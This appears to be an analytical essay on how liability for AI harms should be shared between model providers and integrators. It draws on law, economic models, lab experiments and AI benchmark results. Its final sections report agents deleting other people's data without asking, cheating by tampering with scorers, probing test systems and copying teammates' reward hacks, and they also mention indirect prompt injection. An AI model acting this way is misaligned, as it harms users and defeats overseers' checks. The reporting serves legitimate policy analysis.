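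An obvious objection is that the companies pay twice for one harm. However, Kornhauser and Revesz (1998) report in *Joint Tortfeasors* that a similar rule leads firms to take the right amount of care and to enter the business only when they should, even though the firms can pay more in total than the damage they cause. Under this rule, which Miceli and Segerson proposed in 1991, each company pays for the harm that its own conduct adds. Suppose two firms each dump a tonne of waste at the same landfill, where cleaning up one tonne would cost €1 million but cleaning up two costs €4 million. Each firm's tonne adds €3 million to the cost, so together they pay €6 million for €4 million of damage.

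The result about entry is hard to apply to AI. Each firm at the landfill earns its own profit, whereas a provider and an integrator share the revenue from one product. Suppose a chatbot earns the two companies €150,000 in total and causes €100,000 of expected harm even when both take proper care. The chatbot is worth having, but if each company had to pay for the full harm, they would expect to pay €200,000 in total, so they would withdraw it.

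The state could prevent this by paying them a fixed €100,000 whether or not an accident occurred, which would not change their incentive to take care. But it would have to estimate each product's expected harm in advance, and if it estimated too high, it would subsidise dangerous products.

Double payment also gives the companies and the victim a reason to hide accidents. After a €100,000 accident, the companies would owe €200,000. If they quietly paid the victim €130,000 instead, the victim would gain €30,000 and the companies would save €70,000. Companies that expected to make such deals would have only a little more reason to take care than under an equal split.

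### Negligence without a second payment

A negligence rule can give both companies the same incentive while the victim collects only once. Landes and Posner (1980), in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors*, analysed accidents in which two parties injure a third. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty*, restates and proves their main result. Under this rule, the court requires each party to take the amount of care that is best for society. If only one party falls short, it pays the whole loss; if both do, they divide it; and if neither does, the victim bears it.

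As in the first calculation, each company takes its €60,000 precaution if the other does, to avoid €100,000 of liability. If both skipped their precautions, together they would owe €200,000 for the harm that the precautions would have prevented. However the court split this, at least one company would owe €100,000 or more and would have done better to spend €60,000. Both companies therefore take care, and the court never has to decide the right split.

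Holmström's theorem does not rule this out, because the court can observe each company's care. The two companies also don't have to bear every loss between them, since the victim bears any harm that occurs when both were careful. That is a serious drawback for victims, and it lets the companies ignore this remaining harm when deciding whether to launch a product, which is one of Weil's reasons for preferring strict liability.

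The rule works only under joint and several liability. Kornhauser and Revesz show that, under several liability, a careless company can pay too little because part of the loss is assigned to a careful company, which owes nothing. In the example, the provider might owe only half of the €100,000 and would save money by skipping its €60,000 precaution. Kornhauser and Revesz had already concluded in *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (1989) that some of the rules common-law courts use to divide damages are inefficient.

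Strict liability gives solvent companies too little reason to take care, whether it is joint or several. In the landfill example, a firm that dumps more pays a larger share of the damage, which gives it some reason to dump less, but part of the extra cost still falls on the other firm.

The argument for negligence depends on what courts can find out. Golding first considers a court that makes random errors when measuring care, which the companies cannot predict. If the errors are not too large, the court can usually adjust the required level of care so that both companies still choose the right amount. Some careful companies will nevertheless lose in court.

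If the companies know more than the court, the way they divide the loss matters again. Golding finds that letting the company that pays recover a contribution from the other can then work better than leaving the whole loss with whichever company the victim sued. In a dispute over an AI model, the companies usually do know more, because the provider knows which tests it considered but never ran, while the court mostly sees reports of the tests the provider did run.

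Companies can also become too cautious when they are unsure what a court will require. A provider might block harmless medical questions, or commission uninformative tests because extensive test results would look good at trial. A higher standard of care would make this worse unless courts became better at recognising which precautions reduce harm.

### Minimum standards for one company or both

A regulator can instead set minimum safety levels before any accident happens. Laufer and colleagues study such minimums, backed by strict penalties, in a model with a provider and one or more integrators. Nobody in the model pays damages for an accident.

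The regulator first announces the minimums. The provider and integrator then bargain over how to share the revenue. Next, the provider chooses a level of safety and performance and builds the model, and the integrator improves it for a particular use. If either company abandons the project, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, only safety matters, and each unit of it brings in one unit of revenue. Write g for the safety of the provider's model, s for the safety of the finished product, and δ for the provider's share of the revenue. If the two companies have the same costs, their profits are

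provider: δs − g²

integrator: (1 − δ)s − (s − g)²

With revenue split equally and no regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25, the integrator raises it to 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. This is Holmström's problem again, because each company would add twice as much safety if it received all the revenue.

Now suppose the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 from the integrator and nothing from the provider. This lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the provider can stop its safety work entirely, knowing that the integrator must reach 0.4 anyway. The provider's profit rises to 0.2, while the integrator's falls to 0.04. The integrator still complies because abandoning the product would earn it nothing.

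With this equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 for the integrator alone makes the product less safe than no minimum. A minimum above 0.5 improves safety, but the provider does less than it would without regulation until the minimum reaches about 0.93. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in the safety-only version, such a harmful minimum exists whenever both companies receive some of the revenue.

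Regulating both companies can avoid the problem. If the provider's model must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not keep to an agreement to meet these levels by themselves, because once the provider had done its part, the integrator would earn more by doing less than it promised.

Laufer and colleagues also give an example in which one provider supplies three integrators and performance matters as well as safety. A safety minimum of 1.2 for the integrators alone makes two of the three products less safe and lowers the total safety of all three. A minimum of 0.8 for the provider alone makes every product slightly safer. Imposing both minimums keeps that gain and improves the least safe product, without reducing performance. These numbers have no real-world units, so a regulator cannot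 use them to decide how strict to be.

The researchers then solved 49,686 versions of a game with one provider and one integrator. The minimum safety standards that raised both companies' profits placed roughly equal demands on each. This supports involving both companies, but only if the regulator can measure the model's safety separately from the finished product's.

The warning about one-sided rules applies most directly to negligence. A court that required a set level of safety from every integrator's product, and nothing from providers, would create much the same incentives as the 0.4 minimum. Strict liability works differently, because an integrator that pays a share of the loss does not have to make up for everything the provider leaves undone.

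### The EU's revised product liability directive

The EU's revised directive imposes joint and several liability, but it does not make each company bear the whole loss. Once the company that paid has claimed a contribution from the other, the two have divided a single loss, so Holmström's limit still applies.

DataGuidance, a legal research service, notes that Recital 13 of the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. According to the European Parliament, courts must also consider how other products may affect it if people can be expected to use them together. For example, an AI model that works well alone may fail when an integrator connects it to a booking system.

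The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. If the pharmacy's chatbot misses a recall because the provider's model is defective, a customer who falls ill could have a claim against both companies. The *EU product liability directive 101 chart* adds that the component's maker bears the liability if the component is itself a product and someone connects it to another product without that product's manufacturer having control over the connection.

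The directive also lets a manufacturer that builds a small supplier's software into its product agree by contract not to recover damages from that supplier. This helps a start-up that sells software to a large company, but not a small travel agency that buys a model from a large provider, even though the agency may be easier for a victim to find and sue.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules apply from that day and cover apps, other software and AI systems. They also let consumers claim for lost data. In a country that misses the deadline, victims would generally have to rely on older national law, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

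The directive excludes purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will therefore not be liable under the directive for money the agent loses. It gives the example of the bank JPMorgan, which leaves its customers to bear such losses.

### Small companies and joint liability

If one company is bankrupt, joint liability can make the other pay for all the harm from an accident, even if it played only a small part in causing it. This risk is greater for a small company than for a large provider, which can spread such losses across many products.

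Even when both companies are solvent, joint liability can raise the amount each expects to pay. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a victim with a $100 claim against two equally responsible defendants and a 50% chance of winning against each. Under several liability, each defendant expects to pay $25. Under joint liability, if the two outcomes are independent, each expects to pay $37.50, because the victim recovers the full $100 by winning against either one. This brings each defendant closer to full exposure, but its expected payment depends partly on chance differences in the evidence at trial, as well as on how careful it was.

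When one company can't pay its share, joint liability can also weaken the other's incentive to take care. Suppose an accident is certain, the provider has no money, and an integrator with €6 million could reduce the harm from €10 million to €8 million. If the integrator owes only half the loss, its precaution reduces its payment from €5 million to €4 million. If it owes the whole loss, it loses its €6 million either way, so the precaution saves it nothing. Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one company's insolvency leads the other to act as if it were insolvent too.

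They conclude that neither joint nor several liability is always better. In the landfill model, joint liability works better when the solvent company can pay for everything, and several liability when its wealth is in a middle range. The domino effect also depends on the type of precaution. If the integrator could instead reduce the chance of a €10 million accident, joint liability would put €6 million of its money at risk rather than €5 million, giving it more reason to take care.

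Joint liability can also affect companies that have not had an accident. Jacob and Lovat describe how joint liability, the growing use of strict liability and the difficulty of predicting environmental damage together produced unexpectedly large debts in the United States in the 1980s. Insurers stopped covering environmental damage, and banks became more reluctant to lend to the affected industries. Many states later restricted joint liability. AI harms are also hard to predict, so even careful small integrators could face similar difficulties.

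### Proposals in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The directive would have helped people prove fault under national law, partly by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems. This would have addressed a weakness of negligence rules, which is that victims and courts cannot easily find out how careful an AI company was.

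The withdrawal divided the European Parliament in a debate on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members called for a new AI liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called dropping the directive "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes and asked for a law that also covered testing and development.

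The centre-right member Arba Kokalari answered that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, had taken a similar position at a summit in Dublin that month. But the disagreement does not entirely follow party lines. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, was among those who saw gaps in the law.

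The AI Act lets regulators demand information from the largest providers and fine them, but it does not compensate victims. The product liability directive does, but it has a gap that van Sparrentak wants a new law to fill. It applies to products on the market, while OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. It also gives only natural persons a right to compensation, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to claim for its own losses.

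Several US senators from both parties have proposed civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models when those models are misused. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent cyberattacks by AI agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

The proposal could come closer to full exposure than the EU directive does. Criminal fines go to the state, so a provider and an integrator that paid both fines and damages could together pay more than the victim lost. The fines would need to rise with the harm to have the effect the theory requires. Criminal law also usually requires proof of intent or serious carelessness, so a court would still have to establish what each company knew and did.

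## Does the pivotal party do more safety work?

In the auction model, the pivotal party works harder than its partner at any split that gives both a share. The proof assumes that effort costs both parties the same, that one seller works with one buyer, that they choose their efforts at the same time, and that their efforts are multiplied together. A model provider and its integrators may fit none of these assumptions, so each assumption needs to be tested separately.

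### When one company's safety work is cheaper

Take the pharmacy whose chatbot warns customers about recalled medicines. The chance of avoiding an accident is (θ + x)y, where y is the pharmacy's work on its list of recalls and x is the provider's improvement to the model. Suppose the provider's effort costs ½ax² and the pharmacy's costs ½by², so that a larger a or b makes effort more expensive. If the provider bears a share σ of the loss, the two companies stop adding effort where

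ax = σy

by = (1 − σ)(θ + x)

The first condition gives

x/y = σ/a

The supporting provider therefore does more than the pivotal pharmacy whenever its cost coefficient, a, is less than its share of the loss, σ. If the provider bears 30% of the loss, a has to be below 0.3, less than a third of the value that the auction model gives both parties. If it bears 90%, a only has to be below 0.9. The pharmacy's cost coefficient, b, doesn't affect the ratio, because if the list becomes more expensive to maintain, the pharmacy does less and the provider reduces its support in the same proportion.

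Wang and colleagues also prove that each party does more safety work when it is pivotal than when it is supporting, but this result, too, depends on costs. For example, if a company bears half the loss in either role, and its cost coefficient is 1 while its partner's is 0.4, it does 25% more work as the supporting party than as the pivotal one. This is because its low-cost partner does so much work when pivotal that supporting it becomes very worthwhile.

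### One provider, many integrators

A provider usually sells the same model to many integrators. If m pharmacies use it, each improvement makes all m chatbots safer, and the provider saves its share of the loss on every one. Its condition becomes ax = mσy, so

x/y = mσ/a

The table uses θ = 0.7 and a = b = 2. In the first two rows, the provider bears 30% of the loss. In the last row, each company bears the whole loss, as under the rule that charges both in full.

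| | Provider's effort | Each integrator's effort | Chance of avoiding an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One integrator | 0.039 | 0.259 | 19% |
| Ten integrators | 0.774 | 0.516 | 76% |
| One integrator, each company facing the whole loss | 0.233 | 0.467 | 44% |

With one integrator, the pivotal party does almost seven times as much safety work as the provider. With ten, the provider does 50% more than each integrator. Only the number of integrators has changed, so scale alone can reverse the prediction, and in this example it takes seven integrators to do so. Full exposure makes the two efforts less unequal but leaves the pivotal party ahead, because the ratio of the provider's effort to the pivotal party's becomes 1/a, and a is 2.

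The figures for ten integrators do not fit the pharmacy example, though, because they put θ + x at 1.47. That could be an index of the model's quality, but not the share of recalls it reads correctly. If accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the provider stops at 0.3 and each pharmacy, the pivotal party, does slightly more, at 0.35. If the model starts out much worse, with θ at 0.3, the provider has more to improve and does 0.33, compared with 0.22 for each pharmacy. Scale therefore reverses the ranking only if the model has enough room for improvement.

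The provider's incentive to do safety work also depends on whether that work helps every customer. Training a model to admit that it lacks information helps every travel agency that uses it. But the provider has no more reason to fix one agency's booking connection than if that agency were its only customer, because the fix helps no one else. If the provider is the pivotal party, extra customers raise everyone's effort but don't change the ratio of the provider's effort to any one integrator's.

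### Measuring effort in a common unit

Comparing 0.774 with 0.516 assumes that both measure effort in the same unit. In the formula, one unit of the provider's effort is whatever raises θ by one, while one unit of the integrator's effort is defined by its own effect on safety. Neither unit measures hours or money. If we measured the provider's effort in units half as large, its figure would double even if the provider did no more work.

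The provider's and integrators' safety work can be compared in money, measured here in units of the loss from one accident. With ten integrators, the provider spends about 0.60 and each integrator about 0.27. The provider spends more than twice as much as any one integrator, but the ten integrators together spend 2.66, more than four times as much as the provider. Spread over ten products, the provider's spending is 0.06 per product.

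The supporting provider does more safety work than each pivotal integrator but less than all of them together. Which comparison matters depends on its purpose. A regulator deciding where to send inspectors might care most about the largest single safety budget, which is the provider's. A court dividing the loss from one accident might compare what each company spent on that product, and would find that the integrator spent more.

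### When the integrator can test the model first

In practice the two companies do not choose their efforts at the same time, because the provider trains the model first. Suppose the pharmacy can measure the model's accuracy before it starts on the list. Each recall it adds is worth more if the model reads well, so a better model leads it to do more. The provider knows this, and its improvements now pay off both directly and through the pharmacy's response. The ratio doubles:

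x/y = 2σ/a

With one integrator and the same numbers as in the table, the provider's effort rises from 0.039 to 0.082, the pharmacy's from 0.259 to 0.274, and the chance of avoiding an accident from 19% to 21%. The pivotal party still does more, but the supporting party would do more than it at any cost coefficient below 0.6, compared with 0.3 before.

### When safety efforts add up

All these results assume that one company's effort multiplies the other's. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, considers three other cases for computer systems that several people maintain, in which safety depends on the sum of their efforts, the smallest effort, or the largest. In his model, each unit of effort has a fixed price, and each party gains something if the system works. When the model is applied to liability, a company's gain is the share of the loss it avoids paying. The outcome depends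 on each company's *benefit-cost ratio*, which is this gain divided by the price of a unit of effort.

Suppose the provider and the integrator can both filter out dangerous requests, and protection depends on the total amount of filtering. Neither is pivotal, because either can protect users alone. Each company has a target for the total. The company with the higher benefit-cost ratio has the higher target and does all the filtering, because the other has no reason to add to a total that already exceeds its own target. If costs rose as they do in the auction model, both companies would do some filtering.

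The company that does the safety work may not be the one that can do it most cheaply. Suppose the provider bears 30% of the loss and pays €1 for a unit of filtering, while the integrator bears 70% and pays €2. The integrator has the higher ratio of loss share to cost, 35 against 30, so it does all the filtering at twice the price. If the provider had two such customers, its ratio would be 60 and it would take over the work. Scale therefore matters here as well, and this time it shifts the work to the company with the lower cost.

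Letting the integrator test the provider's model before choosing its own effort encourages both companies to work when their efforts multiply, but may let the provider avoid work when their efforts add up. In the additive case, the company that moves first can do nothing and leave the work to the other. Varian shows that moving in sequence then never makes the system more reliable than choosing simultaneously, and sometimes makes it less reliable. For example, a provider with a slightly higher ratio than the integrator may release a model without a filter, and the integrator will then add less filtering than the provider would have done.

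### When safety depends on the weakest or the best part

*Institution formation in weakest-link games* (Caparrós, Blanco and Finus, 2025) retells an example by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. On a circular island, each citizen owns a slice of land running to the sea and builds the dike at its edge. Everyone's protection depends on the lowest section, so raising one section above its neighbours adds no protection.

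AI products can have the same problem. A thief who wants the pharmacy's customer records can attack the provider's servers or the pharmacy's own, and will choose whichever is easier to break into. Both companies are then indispensable. They do equal amounts of safety work, because neither gains by doing more than the other. Varian finds that the company with the lower benefit-cost ratio sets the level. Lower levels are also stable if both companies choose the same one, so two companies that expect little of each other can both end up doing very little. Even if the provider has more customers, it gains nothing by protecting the records better than its integrators do.

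In other cases one good safeguard is enough. If either company recognises and blocks a request for help with making a poison, the other's check adds nothing. Neither company is indispensable, and ideally only one does the work. Varian expects the company with the higher benefit-cost ratio to do it, but when the two ratios are close, the other could equally well do it instead. Each may also wait for the other, or both may pay for the same check, as in the earlier example of the filter that only one company needed to install.

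These differences affect the choice of liability rule. Varian shows that when efforts add up, the parties do the right amount of safety work if the one that can do it most cheaply bears the whole loss. This is the cheapest cost avoider principle, and he cites Shavell's warning that it is correct only in special circumstances, including when efforts add up. When safety depends on the weakest part, both parties have to work, and Varian concludes that this generally requires a negligence rule instead of strict liability. A court that wanted to place liability on the pivotal party would therefore first have to find out how the two companies' safety work combines.

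### Laboratory tests

Economists have tested these cases with people playing for money. In *Excludability* (Croson, Fatas and colleagues, 2015), economics students at the University of Valencia played in teams of four for ten rounds, followed by a surprise second set of ten. In each round, every student received money and chose how much to put into a team project. The project's output depended on the team's average, lowest or highest contribution, and every member received twice the output, however much they had put in.

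| Output depends on | Average contribution | Output, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| the average contribution | 31% | 31% |
| the lowest contribution | 22% | 13% |
| the highest contribution | 35% | 79% |

When the lowest contribution set the output, teams contributed least and wasted much of what they put in, because anything above the lowest amount had no effect. Contributions fell from 42% in the first round to 21% in the tenth. When the highest contribution set the output, one member giving everything, for a team average of 25%, would have been enough. Teams gave more than that and still fell short of full output, so in some rounds members duplicated each other's contributions and in others nobody gave enough.

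An earlier experiment had more encouraging results for the weakest-part case. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had participants move in turn. As theory predicted, free-riding was least common when the group's outcome depended on the smallest contribution and most common when it depended on the largest. According to Croson and colleagues, this early work used two players. That is closer to one provider and one integrator, especially if the integrator can test the model before deciding what to do. A chain that also includes a data supplier and a company that fine-tunes the model is more like the teams of four.

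A well-known version of the weakest-part game shows why cooperation breaks down. Each player picks a number from 1 to 7 and earns 60 points, plus 20 times the lowest number anyone picked, minus 10 times their own number. If everyone picks 7, each earns 130. A player who picks 7 when someone else picks 1 earns only 10, while a player who picks 1 earns 70 whatever the others do. Caparrós and colleagues report that in many experiments the numbers fell over time. In their own experiment, eight players at a time could choose to join a group that committed its members to the lowest number any of them proposed. This stopped the decline and raised the numbers, though not to the best level. A shared safety standard might help a provider and an integrator in the same way, since neither would have to fear paying for safety work that the other made useless.

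Croson and colleagues also tested a penalty in some teams: whoever contributed least received nothing from the project, unless all members had given the same amount. The penalty raised average contributions from 31% to 88% when the average contribution counted, and from 35% to 99% when the highest counted. But when the highest counted, the team's earnings rose only from 81% to 86% of the maximum, because three of the four contributions were unnecessary. When the lowest counted, the penalty had no statistically clear effect over the whole game. So punishing whichever company did less could produce much duplicated safety work where one good safeguard is enough.

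### Indispensable in general, decisive in one accident

"Pivotal" can also mean something different from what it means in the auction model. For Wang and colleagues, a party is pivotal if nothing works without its effort. In everyday use, an action is pivotal if it changed the outcome on a particular occasion, as when one vote settles an election. In an accident, the pivotal action is the failure without which the harm would not have happened, which lawyers call a *but-for cause*. Here, "decisive" means pivotal in this everyday sense.

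The pharmacy is always indispensable, but it isn't decisive in every accident. If the list includes the recall and the model misreads it, the provider's failure is decisive, even though the provider is the supporting party. If the recall is missing and the model would have misread it anyway, neither failure is decisive, because correcting either one alone would not have prevented the accident.

If the two kinds of failure were independent, a missing recall alone would cause about 68% of accidents and a misreading alone about 8%, while both failures would be present in the other 24% (first row of the earlier table). In the 8%, the pharmacy, as the pivotal party, did its part, and the supporting company's failure caused the harm. A rule that always charged the pivotal party most would still charge the pharmacy most for those accidents. That may be a reasonable way to encourage work on the list,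 but the pharmacy would have good reason to call it unfair.

### Whether people act differently when their choice is decisive

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how people behave when their own choice may not change the outcome. They offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, €10 each to let a healthy laboratory mouse be killed. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, groups of eight decided about eight mice, and all the mice died if at least one member took the money. Participants learned only afterwards that the laboratory would otherwise have killed all the mice.

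When participants decided alone, 46.0% took the money. In groups, 58.6% did, although a refusal that changed the outcome would have saved eight mice instead of one. Every group had at least one member who took the money, so all the mice in the group condition died.

The mice could survive only if every group member refused the money, so each member was indispensable. But one person's refusal was decisive only if the other seven also refused, and half of the participants put the chance of that at 10% or less. Those who thought it less likely took the money more often. Falk and colleagues' explanation is that someone who sees a one-in-four chance of being decisive will give up €10 only if saving the mice is worth more than €40 to them. Still, 17.9% of those who were certain that their choice would make no difference refused the money.

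A second experiment replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept €10 instead of having €15 donated. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled a donation of €120, 58.3% kept the money. When the groups played again after learning the result, the share keeping the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while it barely changed among people deciding alone. In another version, group members chose in turn and could see the earlier choices. Once someone had cancelled the donation, about 95% of those who chose later also took the money.

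These results suggest that being indispensable isn't enough to make people do more if they doubt that others will do their part. In the auction model, the pivotal party has less reason to worry about its partner, because its effort still produces something when the supporting party does nothing. The pharmacy's list is useful even with an unimproved model, as long as the model can already read most recalls. If the model could read almost none, the pharmacy would have little reason to keep a good list, even if the list were indispensable.

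### From students to companies

None of these experiments tests the auction model's prediction directly, because none gives one player a pivotal role and another a supporting one. Such a test would be easy to design. Pairs of players could choose their efforts under the formula (θ + x)y, with known costs and shares, and then swap roles. The results would match the model if the pivotal player did more than a supporting player with one partner but less than a supporting player with ten partners.

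Even then, the behavior of students playing for a few euros would be weak evidence of how much companies spend on safety. A company can calculate expected damages, employ people to reduce them, and learn over many years. It may also care about its reputation or a regulator's reaction, which the laboratory games leave out. I would not use the percentages from these experiments to predict how a provider or an integrator would respond to a liability rule.

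The experiments by Falk and colleagues may be more informative about individual employees. An engineer who could delay a launch to fix a fault may believe that a colleague would approve the launch anyway, or that the other company will catch the fault. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who helped hide Enron's losses, as saying that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else, though he added that this did not excuse him. If employees at both companies reason this way, they may do less to prevent harm than their employers' shares of the liability would suggest.

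No known field study compares the safety work of providers and integrators. Such a study would need records of what each company spent on a product, and a way to divide the cost of the provider's work among all the products that use the model. To be useful for liability law, it would also have to cover the same companies before and after their shares of the loss changed. Comparing budgets at one time could show which company does more, but not which would increase its safety work more if its share of the loss rose.

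## Can the pivotal party be identified in real AI harms?

A rule that puts most of the loss on the pivotal party requires a court to identify that party after each accident. Colorado's rule on relative fault will require a similar comparison between developers and deployers. The auction model suggests asking whether, if one company had done no safety work against this kind of harm, the other could still have prevented it. If not, the first company is pivotal, meaning that it was indispensable to preventing the harm, not merely that it made the mistake this time.

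The answer can change even when the companies stay the same. For example, a hypothetical web-hosting company rents server space to small businesses and gives them an assistant built on a provider's model. The assistant answers questions about the service and can manage customers' files.

### Wrong advice

A restaurant owner asks the assistant whether his plan includes daily backups. The assistant wrongly says it does, so he makes no copies himself and loses a year of bookings when a disk fails.

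As with the travel agency's refund policy, the integrator, here the hosting company, could have supplied the missing terms, and the provider could have trained the model to say when it lacked them. Either precaution would probably have saved the bookings, so neither company is pivotal. Only the hosting company can supply the terms for a correct answer, but if the assistant had said it didn't have them, the owner could have asked a person or made his own copies.

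The pharmacy's recall chatbot is different because giving no answer is dangerous. Customers who get no warning take the medicine, and even a very cautious model can't replace the pharmacy's recall list. The integrator can therefore be pivotal for one chatbot but not for another that works the same way, and a court would have to ask whether giving no answer would have been safe.

Sometimes neither the provider nor the integrator could have done much to prevent the harm. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe a man with a kidney condition who gets an AI-written diet plan from a friend. The plan includes a warning that people with such conditions should see a doctor first. The friend adds his own advice to fast for a day each week, the man ignores the warning, and the fasting puts him in hospital. His doctor testifies that the diet itself was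 safe. The friend and the patient could both have prevented this far more easily than any company.

### Deleted data

Nguyen and colleagues also describe an agent that deletes data it had permission to access. A restaurant owner shares a server with the owner of an electronics shop. He gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the shop's data. The server is full, so the agent deletes orders and deliveries more than a week old without asking, assuming they no longer matter. The shop loses $100,000.

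In their version, one company developed and deployed the agent. If the hosting company had instead built the agent on a provider's model, it could have made its software hold every deletion until a person approved it, or keep deleted files for a month. These precautions would have worked no matter how badly the model judged which files mattered. The provider could have trained the model to ask before deleting files it couldn't identify, which would have made the loss less likely but still possible.

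Neither company is strictly pivotal here either, because a careful enough model would have asked before acting. The cheapest cost avoider principle still gives a good case for charging the hosting company most of the loss, since that company had the cheaper and more reliable precaution. The case is weaker for actions that nobody can undo. For example, nobody can unsend an email, and an agent that sends hundreds a day is of little use if a person has to approve each one, so more depends on the model's judgement.

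Users often complain of such losses. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and an AI classifier labelled 622 of them as destructive actions. The reports are unverified, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy data, because nobody counted the tasks that went well.

### Misuse after further training

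Now suppose the hosting company trains the model further on two years of its technicians' chats with customers. The chats contain no refusals, because the technicians never had to refuse anything, and after the training the assistant refuses dangerous requests less often. A fraudster then rents a server and gets the assistant to help him imitate a bank's website.

The hosting company could have tested the assistant's refusals after the training and limited the assistant to questions about hosting. The provider's options depend on where the training took place. If the hosting company used the provider's own training service, the provider could have run the same test before anyone used the retrained model and monitored requests afterwards. In that case, either company could have stopped the fraud.

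If the hosting company instead downloaded an open-weight model and trained it on its own computers, the provider could do nothing after publishing the model. The hosting company is then pivotal, unless the provider could have made the refusals harder to remove or should not have published the model at all.

A court that found the hosting company pivotal in one case could not reuse that finding in the next. It would also often find that neither company is pivotal, and in those cases the accident model gives no reason to put 68% of the loss on either.

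### Different models on the same tasks

When neither company is indispensable, a court can still ask how much each one's work changes the risk. For the provider, the most direct evidence comes from giving different models the same tasks. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the testing company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should have respected.

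Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests of each model in 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. On these tasks, an integrator that swapped one for the other would change the cheating rate almost eightyfold without altering its own product. Small differences between models are much less informative because the estimates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, for which Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It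 pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The results do not measure how hard each provider worked. Google also made Gemini 4 Neon, which cheated in only 8.0% of runs. Even the ranking of providers depends on the harm, since Google's newest models were among the strongest against *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads.

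Other evidence also suggests that cheating depends on the provider's choices. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reports that cheating was unrelated to a model's capability, and that researchers blame training and alignment techniques. However, the institute's rates vary less between models than Gray Swan's. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, over 475 runs each. How much the choice of model matters therefore also depends on the tasks.

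The integrator chooses which model to use. Anyone can now look up these test results, so an integrator that lets a model with a high cheating rate manage customers' files is taking a risk it could have avoided. A victim could use the same result against the provider for building the model and against the integrator for choosing it.

### Different integrations of the same model

An integrator can also change how often a given model misbehaves. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity exercises under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

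But eight models still passed some exercises by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four models sometimes cheated more when the instructions were stricter. Cheating also shifted from searching the web for solutions to probing the systems that ran the test. If an integrator only forbids a shortcut, the agent may take another one, which is a reason to remove access as well.

Some apparent failures of a model come from unclear instructions. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a game of chess would test its ability. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts. Hoang then defined "your own ability" in the instructions, asking the model to rely on its own thinking, and it used the program in none of five attempts. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few attempts.

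How an integrator connects several agents also matters. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat did so. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Rejecting a cheat gave little protection if other agents could still see it. An integrator can therefore reduce the risk without changing the model, by controlling which agents read each other's work.

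Further training can have effects well beyond the task it was meant for. *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models that learned to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, and then cheated much more on tasks where it was serious. The size of the effect depends on the model. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers trained two open-weight models on examples of exploiting flaws in coding tasks. When nobody asked the models to look for flaws, GPT-OSS 20B exploited them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%.

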